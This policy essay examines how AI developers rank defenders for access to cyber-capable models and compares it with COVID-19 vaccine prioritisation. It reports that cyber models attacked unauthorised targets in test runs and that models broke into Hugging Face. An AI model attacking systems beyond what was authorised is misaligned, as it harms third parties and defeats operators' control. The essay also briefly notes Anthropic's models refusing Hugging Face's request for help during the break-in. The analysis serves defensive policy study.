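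*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes granting access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. These are sensible criteria for deciding who qualifies, but a developer with 50 places and 500 qualified applicants still has to rank them, and the ranking depends on what the developer wants the stage to achieve.

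### A browser maker, a hospital and a consultancy

Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws, and the developer expects rivals to match it in six months. Three organisations apply for access. The first is a browser maker with 300 million users, a large security team and a browser that updates itself. The second is a regional hospital that serves 400,000 people, depends on some equipment that its suppliers no longer update, and has two security staff. The third is a security consultancy with 80 specialists and 60 clients, ten of which are hospitals.

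If the developer wants to remove dangerous flaws from as many people's computers as possible, it should rank the browser maker first. One patch could reach most of the 300 million users within days. The consultancy comes second because it can fix flaws in its clients' systems. The hospital comes last because it can protect only itself and mostly runs software it can't rewrite.

If the developer instead wants to prevent deaths from an attack on a vital service, the hospital comes first, because an attacker who locks its computers could close its emergency department. The consultancy is again second, because it has hospital clients, and the browser maker is last.

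This second ranking shows who most needs protection, but someone else may be better placed to hold the account. Suppose the hospital's two staff could act on 20 of the model's findings in six months, while a team of consultants could act on 200 at the same hospital in that time. The developer would help the hospital more by giving access to the consultancy, on condition that it starts with hospitals. The consultancy ranks second under both objectives, but it may be the best single choice for a developer that cares about both.

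### Three approaches to differential access

In a May 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They argue that developers tend to base access decisions on possible misuse, without working out which defenders could use the capability safely. They set out three approaches, with tighter restrictions for more dangerous capabilities.

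Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities, including those that free models already match. The developer makes the capability widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through early trials or financial incentives. This spreads the benefit quickly and lets small firms experiment, but the developer has little oversight of how people use it.

For medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities, the report recommends an approach called Manage Access. The developer sorts users into tiers, gives the most trusted ones the most freedom, and reviews the tiers as the model and its users change. This benefits more defenders than tighter restrictions would, but it requires a good deal of administration, which can delay legitimate users. Badly designed tiers can also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations.

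Deny by Default limits a capability to a few selected defenders. The report reserves it for extreme cases, such as a model that gives criminal gangs the powers of a national intelligence agency, or one that finds and exploits flaws so fast that the normal disclosure process becomes obsolete. Most defenders could be left without the capability while a hostile state steals the model or builds its own. The model's operator can reduce this danger by running simulated attacks for other organisations, which then learn their weaknesses without getting access to the model.

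To choose an approach, a developer first rates the model's cybersecurity skill on a scale from no ability to that of a well-resourced state. If the ratings vary by area, the developer uses the highest. Skill is only a rough substitute for risk, because it leaves out what attackers can already do, but it is much easier to measure.

The developer then judges each defender by its criticality, meaning how much others depend on it, and its maturity, meaning how securely and quickly it could adopt the tool. "Keystone defenders", such as the makers of major operating systems, score high on both. The report gives priority to them and to "low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy companies. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers, come next because they are less critical but can adopt new tools quickly.

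This advice is in tension with the report's recommendation to give advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet a baseline for security and capacity, which many low-maturity critical actors presumably would not meet. Its solution for the energy sector is to look beyond the operators to the firms that supply and protect them. The same reasoning favours the consultancy over the hospital, and it works only if those firms serve the organisations in need.

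Glasswing looks much like one of the report's proposals, a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders that would test and patch widely used software. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, the examples they gave in 2025, all became partners. The report classed this proposal under Manage Access, but a group of 50 organisations is arguably closer to Deny by Default.

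### Which defenders need help first

By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon thought developers were managing access without doing enough to promote it. They called for triage, or deciding whom to help first when there is not time to help everyone, and compared it to vaccinating the most vulnerable people first. A developer or government can triage by reach, starting with cloud companies and security providers that already have many customers, or by consequence, starting with the places where a breach would do the most damage.

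In judging consequence, they advise against relying on the official US category of "critical infrastructure", which is broad enough to include shopping malls. Among civilian systems, energy, water, transport and communications should come first because losing them causes immediate and widespread harm. Among military systems, nuclear command comes first, but planners should also consider that armed forces depend on civilian ports.

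Recovery time also matters. An electricity grid with good fail-safes might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant or rail line could take days. If outages of two services would cause equal harm per day, the service that takes longer to restore should rank higher.

Some of the most important candidates are outside these sectors but make products that all of them depend on. For example, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source package, and stole login details from people who installed it. Security products can be dangerous in the same way because they often have broad access to a network. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network. Hardware makers could get access next if there is time, since hardware flaws are rare but affected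 machines may stay in service for decades.

Ee and Kraprayoon's most useful addition is probably the distinction between receiving a model and being able to use it. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are often what they call "trailing-edge organisations", with old systems and chronic underinvestment in security. These organisations managed with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI makes them easier to attack. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that suit these organisations and to send engineers who can install them. An American health research agency is already spending over $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. Preparing a hospital to use such tools takes longer than creating an account, so the work would have to start well before the hospital's turn for access.

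### Project Glasswing's first 200 partners

Anthropic started with organisations that have wide reach. Its launch partners were three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 more organisations got access too. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits matter for selection because they keep cost from excluding small groups of volunteers.

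Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the second round, which extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. It added industries that the programme had largely missed, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners are vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

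The second round therefore gave more weight to consequence, but only at a very large scale. A regional hospital or a town's water company would fall far short of 100 million people, so the new healthcare and water partners are presumably large operators or suppliers. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic declined to name the new partners and its announcement did not spell out the security requirements, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

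The countries were all on good terms with the United States. They included Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The telecoms group BT was the first British company to join, as Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reported.

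Anthropic said it would next prioritise more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, well under 1% of that number.

### GPT-6 Astra's order of groups

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in two overlapping sequences, one for its advanced cybersecurity capabilities and one for the model in general. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of "alpha testers" would get the advanced capabilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for defenders. The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

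The general model went to some approved cybersecurity customers on 3 September. Fortune (2026) reported that they could use it for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. Other paying customers were to follow within days, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would not get access. 9to5Mac noted that GPT-5.6 had followed a similar order.

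OpenAI gave the alpha testers early access partly because of what they could protect and partly to learn from them. It expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at launch, and skilled defenders are well placed to notice when a model refuses a reasonable request. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but it didn't say how it would measure that.

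The preference for paying customers is harder to justify on safety grounds. A payment record makes someone a little easier to trace, but criminals can afford a subscription. Giving paying customers earlier access makes more sense as a way to ration computing power and earn revenue, so describing the whole sequence as a ranking of defenders would be misleading.

### The complaint about fairness

Ee and Kraprayoon observed that Glasswing's initial group was heavily weighted towards large US firms, although important parts of the world's digital infrastructure are elsewhere. When Vickers wrote about the programme, the UK was still in talks with Anthropic about access for British banks and businesses. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on the consequences for Africa, found no African organisation in the programme. It argues that this was because a private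 American company had made a decision that no African government's policy could change, and not because Africans had failed to apply or negotiate.

The paper's stronger point is that poorly funded defenders without access during the exclusive window would have no time to prepare for the attacks that follow. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Attackers can use those models immediately, while these defenders still have to find money and staff.

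Critics also object to the power that this gives developers and governments. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from basic security. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns of a dangerous precedent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that the defensive advantage goes to those who can access, afford and operate the best systems. It also points out that foreign access can be revoked, which the export controls of June 2026 had just demonstrated to every foreign customer of Fable 5.

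Anthropic responds that early access protects far more people than receive it. It said in May that fixing flaws in the partners' code reduces the risk for the many organisations that rely on that code and for billions of end users. This is a good answer for shared software that updates itself, because a clinic in Nairobi and a bank in New York get the same repair if they use the same browser.

Partners can also pass on what they learn. Tolomia reports that large American banks shared findings with community and regional banks that had no access. Anthropic at first required partners to keep findings inside the programme, but it later let them inform regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure. That change probably did more for fairness than admitting a few more partners would have.

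Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found a less expected benefit. Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws reported about half as many in the code of firms with access and more in the code of other firms, so some of their effort moved to companies that Anthropic had left out. But Mosk also found that the restricted release creates a gap in software security between firms in different countries. His comparison is with Chinese and Russian technology firms, so it offers little evidence about how hospitals or African utilities fared.

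Anthropic's answer depends on four conditions. People without early access must use the same software as those with it, the flaw must be in that software, its maker must produce a patch, and the people without early access must install the patch before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

These conditions often don't hold for the organisations with the strongest complaint. A hospital with equipment that its supplier no longer supports gets no patch. wolfSSL, a security library in which Mythos Preview found a serious flaw, is in billions of devices, and the repair has to reach each one. Even large businesses leave open 45% of the vulnerabilities they discover in a year, according to a 2025 report that Vickers cites. Many attacks also don't need a software flaw. The attackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, in 2021 got in through a remote connection that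 lacked a second login check, so a patch from Microsoft or Apple would not have stopped them.

Shared repairs also cannot replace access for an organisation that is already under attack. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Ranking organisations by sector or number of users would not have reliably predicted that Hugging Face would need help that week. Developers could reserve some places for emergencies, with a quick way to check that an applicant is the victim.

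## What vaccination programmes show about order and speed

Ee and Kraprayoon compared helping software defenders to vaccinating the most vulnerable people first. Their comparison draws on a choice governments faced in the winter of 2020–21, when companies had developed COVID-19 vaccines but for months could supply only a small part of any population. Governments had to decide whom to vaccinate first, and how strictly to keep to that order when delay meant more deaths.

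### Direct and indirect protection

A dose of vaccine can protect the person who receives it, which epidemiologists call direct protection, and the people that person would otherwise have infected, which they call indirect protection. For example, a dose can make an 85-year-old less likely to die of the disease, or stop a 25-year-old bar worker from catching the virus and passing it on to an 85-year-old customer. COVID-19 forced a choice between the two kinds of protection because old people were the most likely to die of it, while younger adults met more people and spread it more.

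The better choice depends partly on the objective. A government that wants the fewest infections should usually start with the people who spread the virus most. One that wants the fewest deaths has to compare vaccinating the old with vaccinating the people who might infect them. The result depends on how easily the virus spreads, which epidemiologists measure by the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is barely above 1, vaccinating a fairly small number of sociable young adults may end the epidemic, but if it is much higher, the old will still catch the virus from other people.

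A small supply of doses can protect the frailest people but does little to slow a fast epidemic. A vaccine that prevents illness but leaves people just as infectious gives no indirect protection.

In December 2020 nobody knew how far the new vaccines would reduce transmission. SPI-M-O, a group of modellers who advised the UK government, ran its models with reductions from 0% to 75%. The UK's expert committee on vaccination, JCVI (2020), considered whether to try to interrupt transmission or to protect the people most likely to die. It noted that interrupting transmission would require vaccinating a large proportion of the population. The UK did not yet have enough doses for that, so the committee chose the second approach.

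### How the UK ranked its age groups

The committee ranked groups largely by how many people health workers would have to vaccinate to prevent one death. *The burden of COVID-19 in French Guiana* gives a common formula for this number: 1 ÷ (a × f × e), where a is the share of unvaccinated people who catch the disease in a year, f is the share of those infected who die, and e is the share of deaths that the vaccine prevents. If 10% of a group would catch the disease, 5% of those infected would die, and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, health workers would have to vaccinate about 220 people to prevent one death.

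Gong and McDonald (2020) estimated the number for the UK's priority groups from deaths early in the pandemic.

| Group | People | COVID-19 deaths | Vaccinations to prevent one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-home residents | 0.5 million | 22,800 | 20 |
| Others aged 80 and over | 3.0 million | 18,900 | 160 |
| Aged 75 to 79 | 2.2 million | 6,300 | 350 |
| Aged 70 to 74 | 3.3 million | 5,600 | 600 |

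The last column is roughly the number of people divided by the number of deaths. This assumes that a similar wave would follow and that the vaccine would prevent every death. If it prevented only 90% of deaths in each group, every figure would rise by about a ninth and the order would stay the same.

On these figures, 500,000 doses would prevent about 22,800 deaths if given in care homes, 3,100 if given to other people over 80, or 800 if given to people in their early seventies. Care homes should therefore go first, followed by everyone else in order of age, oldest first. In remarks that appear in East Devon Watch's *The statistics and arguments behind vaccine roll out priorities* (2021), committee member Adam Finn said that preventing one death would take more than 1,000 vaccinations among people in their sixties and close to 50,000 among teachers or police officers.

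The committee placed frontline health and care workers joint second with the over-80s, partly to keep hospitals and care services running. Gong and McDonald count 900 deaths among these 2.5 million workers, or one for every 2,800, so their own risk of death would not have placed them that high.

A different objective could also have changed the order. *Impact of COVID-19 on care-home mortality and life expectancy in Scotland* found that care-home residents accounted for about half of COVID-19 deaths but only a quarter of the years of life lost, because residents who died lost between two and three years each on average. Residents would probably still have come first in the UK, because preventing one death among other over-80s took eight times as many doses. Vaccinating those over-80s first would have been justified only if each death prevented saved about 19 years of life. The gaps between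 the other age groups are much smaller, so the choice of measure matters more there. *Must We Vaccinate the Most Vulnerable?* adds that minimising deaths may not produce the best overall health, since young people who survive can suffer from long COVID.

These numbers go out of date quickly. *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate* reports that in Austria in 2024, preventing one death outside nursing homes took an estimated 1,215 vaccinations among people aged 85 and over, 4,882 among those aged 75 to 84, and 415,714 among those aged 40 to 59. The order by age was the same as in the UK's estimates, but each dose prevented far fewer deaths.

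### What the models found

The UK's calculation leaves out indirect protection. To include it, researchers have to simulate the epidemic. No country can test two vaccination orders on itself, so nearly all the evidence on order comes from models.

In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) simulated a year of the epidemic. Their model included how often age groups meet, how easily each catches the virus and how likely each is to die from it. They compared five strategies, which gave priority to under-20s, people aged 20 to 49, all adults, people aged 60 and over, or no one. In the main simulations, they assumed that the vaccine was 90% effective and blocked transmission, and that 0.2% of the population was vaccinated each day.

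Vaccinating people aged 20 to 49 first always minimised infections. It also minimised deaths when R0 was 1.2 or less, but when R0 was 1.3 or more, starting with people aged 60 and over did so. Even at an R0 of 1.15, starting with the older group prevented more deaths if the vaccine blocked no more than half of transmission. Where starting with the younger group prevented more deaths, the advantage was usually small.

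In *Age-Stratified COVID-19 Spread Analysis and Vaccination*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found a similar switch using a different kind of model, a network of individual contacts. With enough vaccine for 10% of the population, starting with people aged 20 to 39 saved more lives when R0 was below 1.36, and starting with people over 60 saved more when it was higher. Their explanation is that a small reduction in transmission greatly shrinks a slow epidemic but hardly affects a fast one.

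The best order of vaccination depends on the age pattern of deaths from a disease as well as on how fast it spreads. *Effects of infection fatality ratio and social contact matrices on vaccine prioritization* (Schulenburg, Cota and colleagues, 2022) used data from Brazil, Germany and Uganda. It found that vaccinating the most vulnerable first was best over a much wider range of conditions for COVID-19 than for seasonal influenza.

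In an earlier influenza model, *Modelling the strategies for age specific vaccination scheduling during influenza pandemic outbreaks*, Knipl and Röst (2009) compared five vaccination schedules that differed only in the order of age groups. They modelled the 2009 pandemic with an R0 of 1.4 and a campaign that reached 60% of every age group in 90 days. The best schedule began with the people who had the most contacts, starting with ages 10 to 19 and leaving people over 65 until last. Compared with starting with the over-65s, it spared up to 10% of the population from infection. When the campaign began early, it even protected the over-65s better, with 0.5% of them catching influenza instead of 1.4%.

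Vaccinating the old first also led to more deaths in this model, from 50% more when the campaign started late to six times as many when it started early. The 2009 virus was unusually deadly for children and young adults, who were also spreading it, so protecting the vulnerable and slowing the spread meant vaccinating many of the same people. This explains the apparent conflict with the COVID-19 models. When Knipl and Röst instead used the death pattern of the 1957 pandemic, which mostly killed the old, the schedules led to similar numbers of deaths.

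### Vaccines that protect only partly

Many models assume that a vaccinated person is either fully immune or not immune at all. A vaccine may instead be "leaky", meaning that it reduces the risk at each exposure without removing it. Suppose each contact with an infected person carries a 10% risk and the vaccine halves it. For someone with five such contacts, the total risk falls from 41% to 23%. For someone with 50, it falls only from over 99% to 92%. A leaky vaccine can therefore do least for people with the most contacts, who are the people a plan to stop the spread would vaccinate first.

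Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies*, tested this in a simulated community based on a survey of 2,279 residents. They vaccinated the most exposed half, the oldest half or a random half, and ran each case 100 times. At low transmission, vaccinating the most exposed reduced both the epidemic's peak and total infections. At intermediate levels, it still lowered the peak, but more people were infected overall than when the oldest went first. At very high levels, nearly everyone was infected whatever the order, and vaccinating the oldest was slightly better on both measures.

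Vaccinating the oldest residents led to fewer expected deaths than random vaccination at every combination of transmission and vaccine efficacy. Vaccinating the most exposed led to more deaths than random vaccination, because many old residents had few contacts and so were not vaccinated. However, the survey covers only one community, and in one artificial network the researchers tried, vaccinating the most exposed also reduced deaths.

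### Checking the order against Israel's 2021 waves

Kekić, Dehning and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating vaccine allocation strategies using simulation-assisted causal modelling*, came closer to a real test. They used Israel's 2021 records of infections, severe cases and vaccinations to estimate what would have happened if the country had given the same number of doses in a different order. Israel had generally started with people over 60, nursing-home residents, health workers and some patients.

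In the wave from December 2020 to April 2021, Israel's actual vaccination order led to 184 severe cases per 100,000 people, and the researchers estimated that strictly vaccinating the oldest first would have led to 177. For the wave that began in June, the figures were 126 and 84. They concluded that the real programme may have been close to the best possible, because finishing one age group before starting the next would cause delays in any country. That is convincing for the earlier wave but rather generous for the later one, where the estimate for the strict order is a third lower. They also assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way under every order, which probably exaggerates the bad outcomes.

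Vaccinating the young first would have reduced infections in the earlier wave but increased them in the later one, which began during the school holidays, when children were spreading the virus less. To vaccinate the main spreaders first, a government has to know who they are at the time. The people most likely to die of COVID-19 are easier to identify, because age predicts this well whether or not schools are open.

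*Models of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation* (Saadi, Chi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 43 models, most of which prioritised older people to minimise deaths. Nineteen put older people first, and seven more favoured older people with other illnesses or older people alongside another group. Ten reached a different result on deaths, at least in part, usually because they distinguished people with far more contacts than average, such as essential workers. Models that aimed to minimise infections mostly favoured younger adults or people with many contacts. In 17 of the 43, the recommended order could change with conditions, most often the supply of vaccine, the share of people vaccinated or the speed of the campaign.

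### First doses for more people

The UK could also speed up protection by delaying second doses. The early vaccines required two doses, three or four weeks apart. On 2 December 2020 JCVI noted some evidence that a single dose gave high short-term protection, but still advised the approved two-dose schedule. By the end of the month the UK had decided to allow up to 12 weeks between doses, so that more people could have their first one sooner.

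The figures for each age group show when delaying second doses makes sense. Suppose one dose prevents a share e₁ of deaths and two doses prevent a larger share e₂. A second dose for someone over 80 then prevents (e₂ − e₁)/160 deaths on average, while a first dose for someone aged 75 to 79 prevents e₁/350. The first dose is the better use if e₁ is more than about 69% of e₂. The threshold rises to 89% if the choice is between a second dose for a care-home resident and a first dose for someone over 80 living elsewhere, so the case for delay is weakest for the people at greatest risk.

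This calculation counts the second dose as lost, although the UK only postponed it, so it understates the case for delaying that dose. It also leaves out the possibility that protection from the first dose fades before the second, which would weaken the case for delay. *Comparison between one and two dose SARS-CoV-2 vaccine prioritization* models the same choice for a fixed number of doses, using the UK's priority groups and their risks of death.

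By mid-February 2021, the UK had offered a first dose to everyone in its top four priority groups, and more than 15 million people had taken one, according to Jain and Lorgelly (2021). That is an average of about 0.3% of the population a day since the programme began in December, about 1.5 times the main rate in Bubar and colleagues' model. Those four groups had accounted for at least 86% of the early deaths, according to Gong and McDonald's figures.

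The number of lives the longer interval saved is harder to estimate. The change clearly freed doses for people who had not yet had one, but the count of first doses doesn't show what happened to people who waited longer for their second. The UK was also in lockdown that winter, so a fall in deaths would not by itself show that the decision was right.

### Precise rules and fast delivery

Age is a rough guide to risk, and finer rules can prevent more deaths per dose. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccination modelling for safe surgery to save lives* estimated that preventing one death in a year would take 1,840 vaccinations in the general population aged 70 and over, but 351 among people of that age who needed cancer surgery. The figure for cancer patients aged 50 to 69 who needed surgery was 559, which also put them ahead of the general population aged 70 and over. But someone has to define each extra category,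 find the people in it and check that they belong there.

The UK kept its rules fairly simple, with nine groups, mostly defined by age, containing about 32 million people. According to the Local Government Association, the committee thought an age-based programme was most likely to achieve fast delivery and high uptake among those at greatest risk. Doctors' records already contained patients' ages, so clinics could invite people without asking for proof of eligibility. The committee also allowed local organisers some flexibility to deal with problems such as storing the vaccine.

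The United States prioritised people for COVID-19 vaccination by a mix of age, occupation and illness. According to *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*, Phase 1a covered health workers and residents of long-term care facilities. Phase 1b added frontline essential workers and people aged 75 and over. Phase 1c added other essential workers, people aged 65 to 74, and younger adults with high-risk conditions. A clinic can quickly check someone's age, but whether a warehouse clerk counts as a frontline worker may be disputed.

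Critics blamed these detailed rules for slow starts in many states, and in January 2021 federal officials urged states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over. The criticism is plausible, but many states were also short of staff and money and did not know how many doses they would receive, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

The UK figures give a rough idea of how much delay a strict priority order can justify. Outside care homes, preventing one death takes about 160 vaccinations among people over 80, compared with about 276 among everyone over 70. Vaccinating the over-80s first therefore prevents more deaths per day than opening clinics to everyone over 70, unless it slows vaccination by more than about 42%. Once the over-80s are done, the difference in risk between the remaining groups is smaller, so vaccinating people aged 75 to 79 before those aged 70 to 74 is worthwhile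 only if it slows vaccination by less than about 24%.

Models also suggest that delaying vaccination can be very harmful during a growing epidemic. Knipl and Röst found that starting ten days later could raise the share of people infected by up to six percentage points, even with the best order. They also modelled a conventional plan to vaccinate high-risk groups and key workers before schoolchildren and the general public. Under that plan, vaccinating 60% of people in 120 days worked less well than vaccinating 45% in 90 days, because the longer phases made schoolchildren wait while they were spreading the virus.

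One of the ten exceptions in Saadi and colleagues' review depends on a similar effect. The researchers in that study favoured vaccinating people without health conditions first, but they assumed that vaccinating the vulnerable would take as long as vaccinating the much larger remaining population. If vulnerable people are that hard to reach, extra staff may help more than changing the order. Kekić and colleagues found that persuading more old people to accept the vaccine prevented a larger number of severe cases than giving the same number of extra doses to any other age group.

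### Findings for other scarce protective goods

A few narrow findings from vaccination programmes could apply to any protective good that is scarce at first, though they may not apply to access to AI models. Distributors have to choose an objective before ranking anyone, because saving lives, saving years of life and reducing infections can each put a different group first. Ranking people by how much harm each unit prevents works best when risk differs greatly between groups and organisers can observe it without investigating each applicant.

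Order matters most while supplies arrive slowly. In Knipl and Röst's model, a less intensive campaign widened the gap between good and bad schedules. As supply grows, organisers lose less by simplifying the rules. If doses would otherwise go unused, they should open vaccination to the next group before they have reached everyone in the current one. When part of the full dosage gives most of the protection, spreading the supply more widely can help more people, provided those next in line face a similar risk. However, faster delivery leaves less time to notice rare side effects before many people have received the vaccine.

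## Giving each group its own level of access

An AI developer can give different groups the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public might get strict safeguards, a bank's security team looser ones, and penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, looser still. The public then gets some version of the model early, while the riskiest uses stay with people the developer has checked. But the developer has to check those people and monitor what they do, and it can do either badly.

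### How one model becomes several

A developer can restrict a hosted model by training it to refuse requests or by putting classifiers around it. The developer can easily switch off a classifier for one customer, but changing what the model itself refuses usually means training another version.

OpenAI loosens both the screening around a model and the model's own refusals for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, removes the screening around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol itself still refuses some requests, such as requests to attack a live system to test it. Customers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

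OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because the model still refused. But these requests are among the most dangerous in security work, so the figures don't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary tasks such as reviewing code.

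A more permissive version of a model is not always more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter reports. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's security tests. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, the top tier mostly gives users permission rather than added ability, and anyone who gets past Astra's safeguards can do most of what GPT-6 Cyber allows.

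Developers can also limit the networks from which people use a model and what the model may do with software tools. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. This guards against harmful actions by the model as well as misuse by the user, which matters after the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model a hard assignment and placed other services nearby that were deliberately easy to break into. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions added, the rate fell to zero. However, OpenAI had also trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber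 to Daybreak Red customers*. The improvement may be smaller in situations less like that incident.

### One request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a security team that wants to confirm it has fixed a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The team asks the model for a program that demonstrates the flaw. If the program works on an unpatched system and fails on the patched one, the fix has probably worked.

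With default access to GPT-5.5, the team may get only a warning that its request looks risky, with a link to the verification programme. Otherwise the model declines to write the exploit and offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions or rules for spotting attacks in system logs. A scanner can confirm that the team has installed the patched version, which is enough for many organisations, but it can't show that the attack now fails on the team's own setup.

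For a verified team, the model writes the demonstration, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions for both. It then offers to add a patched server for comparison. The team can run the whole test on its own machine.

The team next asks the model to run the demonstration against a live system at a specific address. At the verified level, the model declines and offers to help check which of the team's own systems are exposed. At the most permissive of the three levels, GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the live test and tries it on the practice server first.

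The user in OpenAI's example names an address but offers no evidence of permission to attack it, and a criminal could type the same words. At this level, OpenAI therefore relies mainly on its earlier check of the account holder and on monitoring. Even so, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to steal login details or write malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*.

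### OpenAI's programme from February to November

OpenAI built these levels up over nine months in 2026.

| Date | Step | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber begins | People who verify their identity meet fewer refusals; more permissive models are by invitation |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Extra tiers, with a specially trained model for the highest ones |
| 7 May | Three levels around GPT-5.5 | Default, verified, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure |
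| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Release after the preview |
| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red | Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models; Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red customers first; GPT-5.6-Cyber opens to all of Red |

The June date comes from The Hacker News (2026). The programme began because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. A classifier given only those words has to allow both people or block both. A developer that knows who is asking can treat them differently.

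OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) set out a fairly open version of this idea. OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to verify people by clear, objective criteria and automate more of the process over time, so that both small and large defenders could qualify.

The upper tier has moved away from that ideal. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, it was accepting Red applications only from businesses, although a few individuals had access as exceptions. Red customers also needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. These restrictions are understandable for a model that OpenAI rates Critical, but OpenAI is now making the kind of central decision it had hoped to avoid.

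Blue has also become less useful for anyone who wants the latest models. It relaxes the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but generally not on Astra or the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. On 5 November OpenAI said it was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. But at the end of the month, Blue users still got Astra with the public's safeguards unless their organisation also had Red. Independent researchers therefore had to choose between an older model that refused fewer requests and a newer one with the same safeguards as the public got.

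A single company may need more than one tier. In a customer story, OpenAI describes how the web-hosting company GoDaddy gives developers Blue for reviewing code and sorting reported flaws, and gives security staff Red for attacking the company's products. Most of the developers don't need a model that writes exploits, and keeping it from them leaves fewer accounts that an attacker could steal to use it.

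### What applicants must prove and accept

The requirements become stricter with each level. These were OpenAI's at the end of November 2026.

| Level | What the applicant must provide | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing about security work | The usual safeguards apply |
| Blue, for an individual | Proof of identity, age of at least 18, a paid plan and a physical security key | Authorised defensive work only |
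| Blue, for an organisation | An application from an administrator and, if asked, details of its security skills and plans | Internal use only; an administrator chooses who has access |
| Red | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised testing and research, with tighter access controls |
| GPT-6 Cyber, within Red | Further approval and a verified security setup | Requests through the programming interface must come from approved network addresses |

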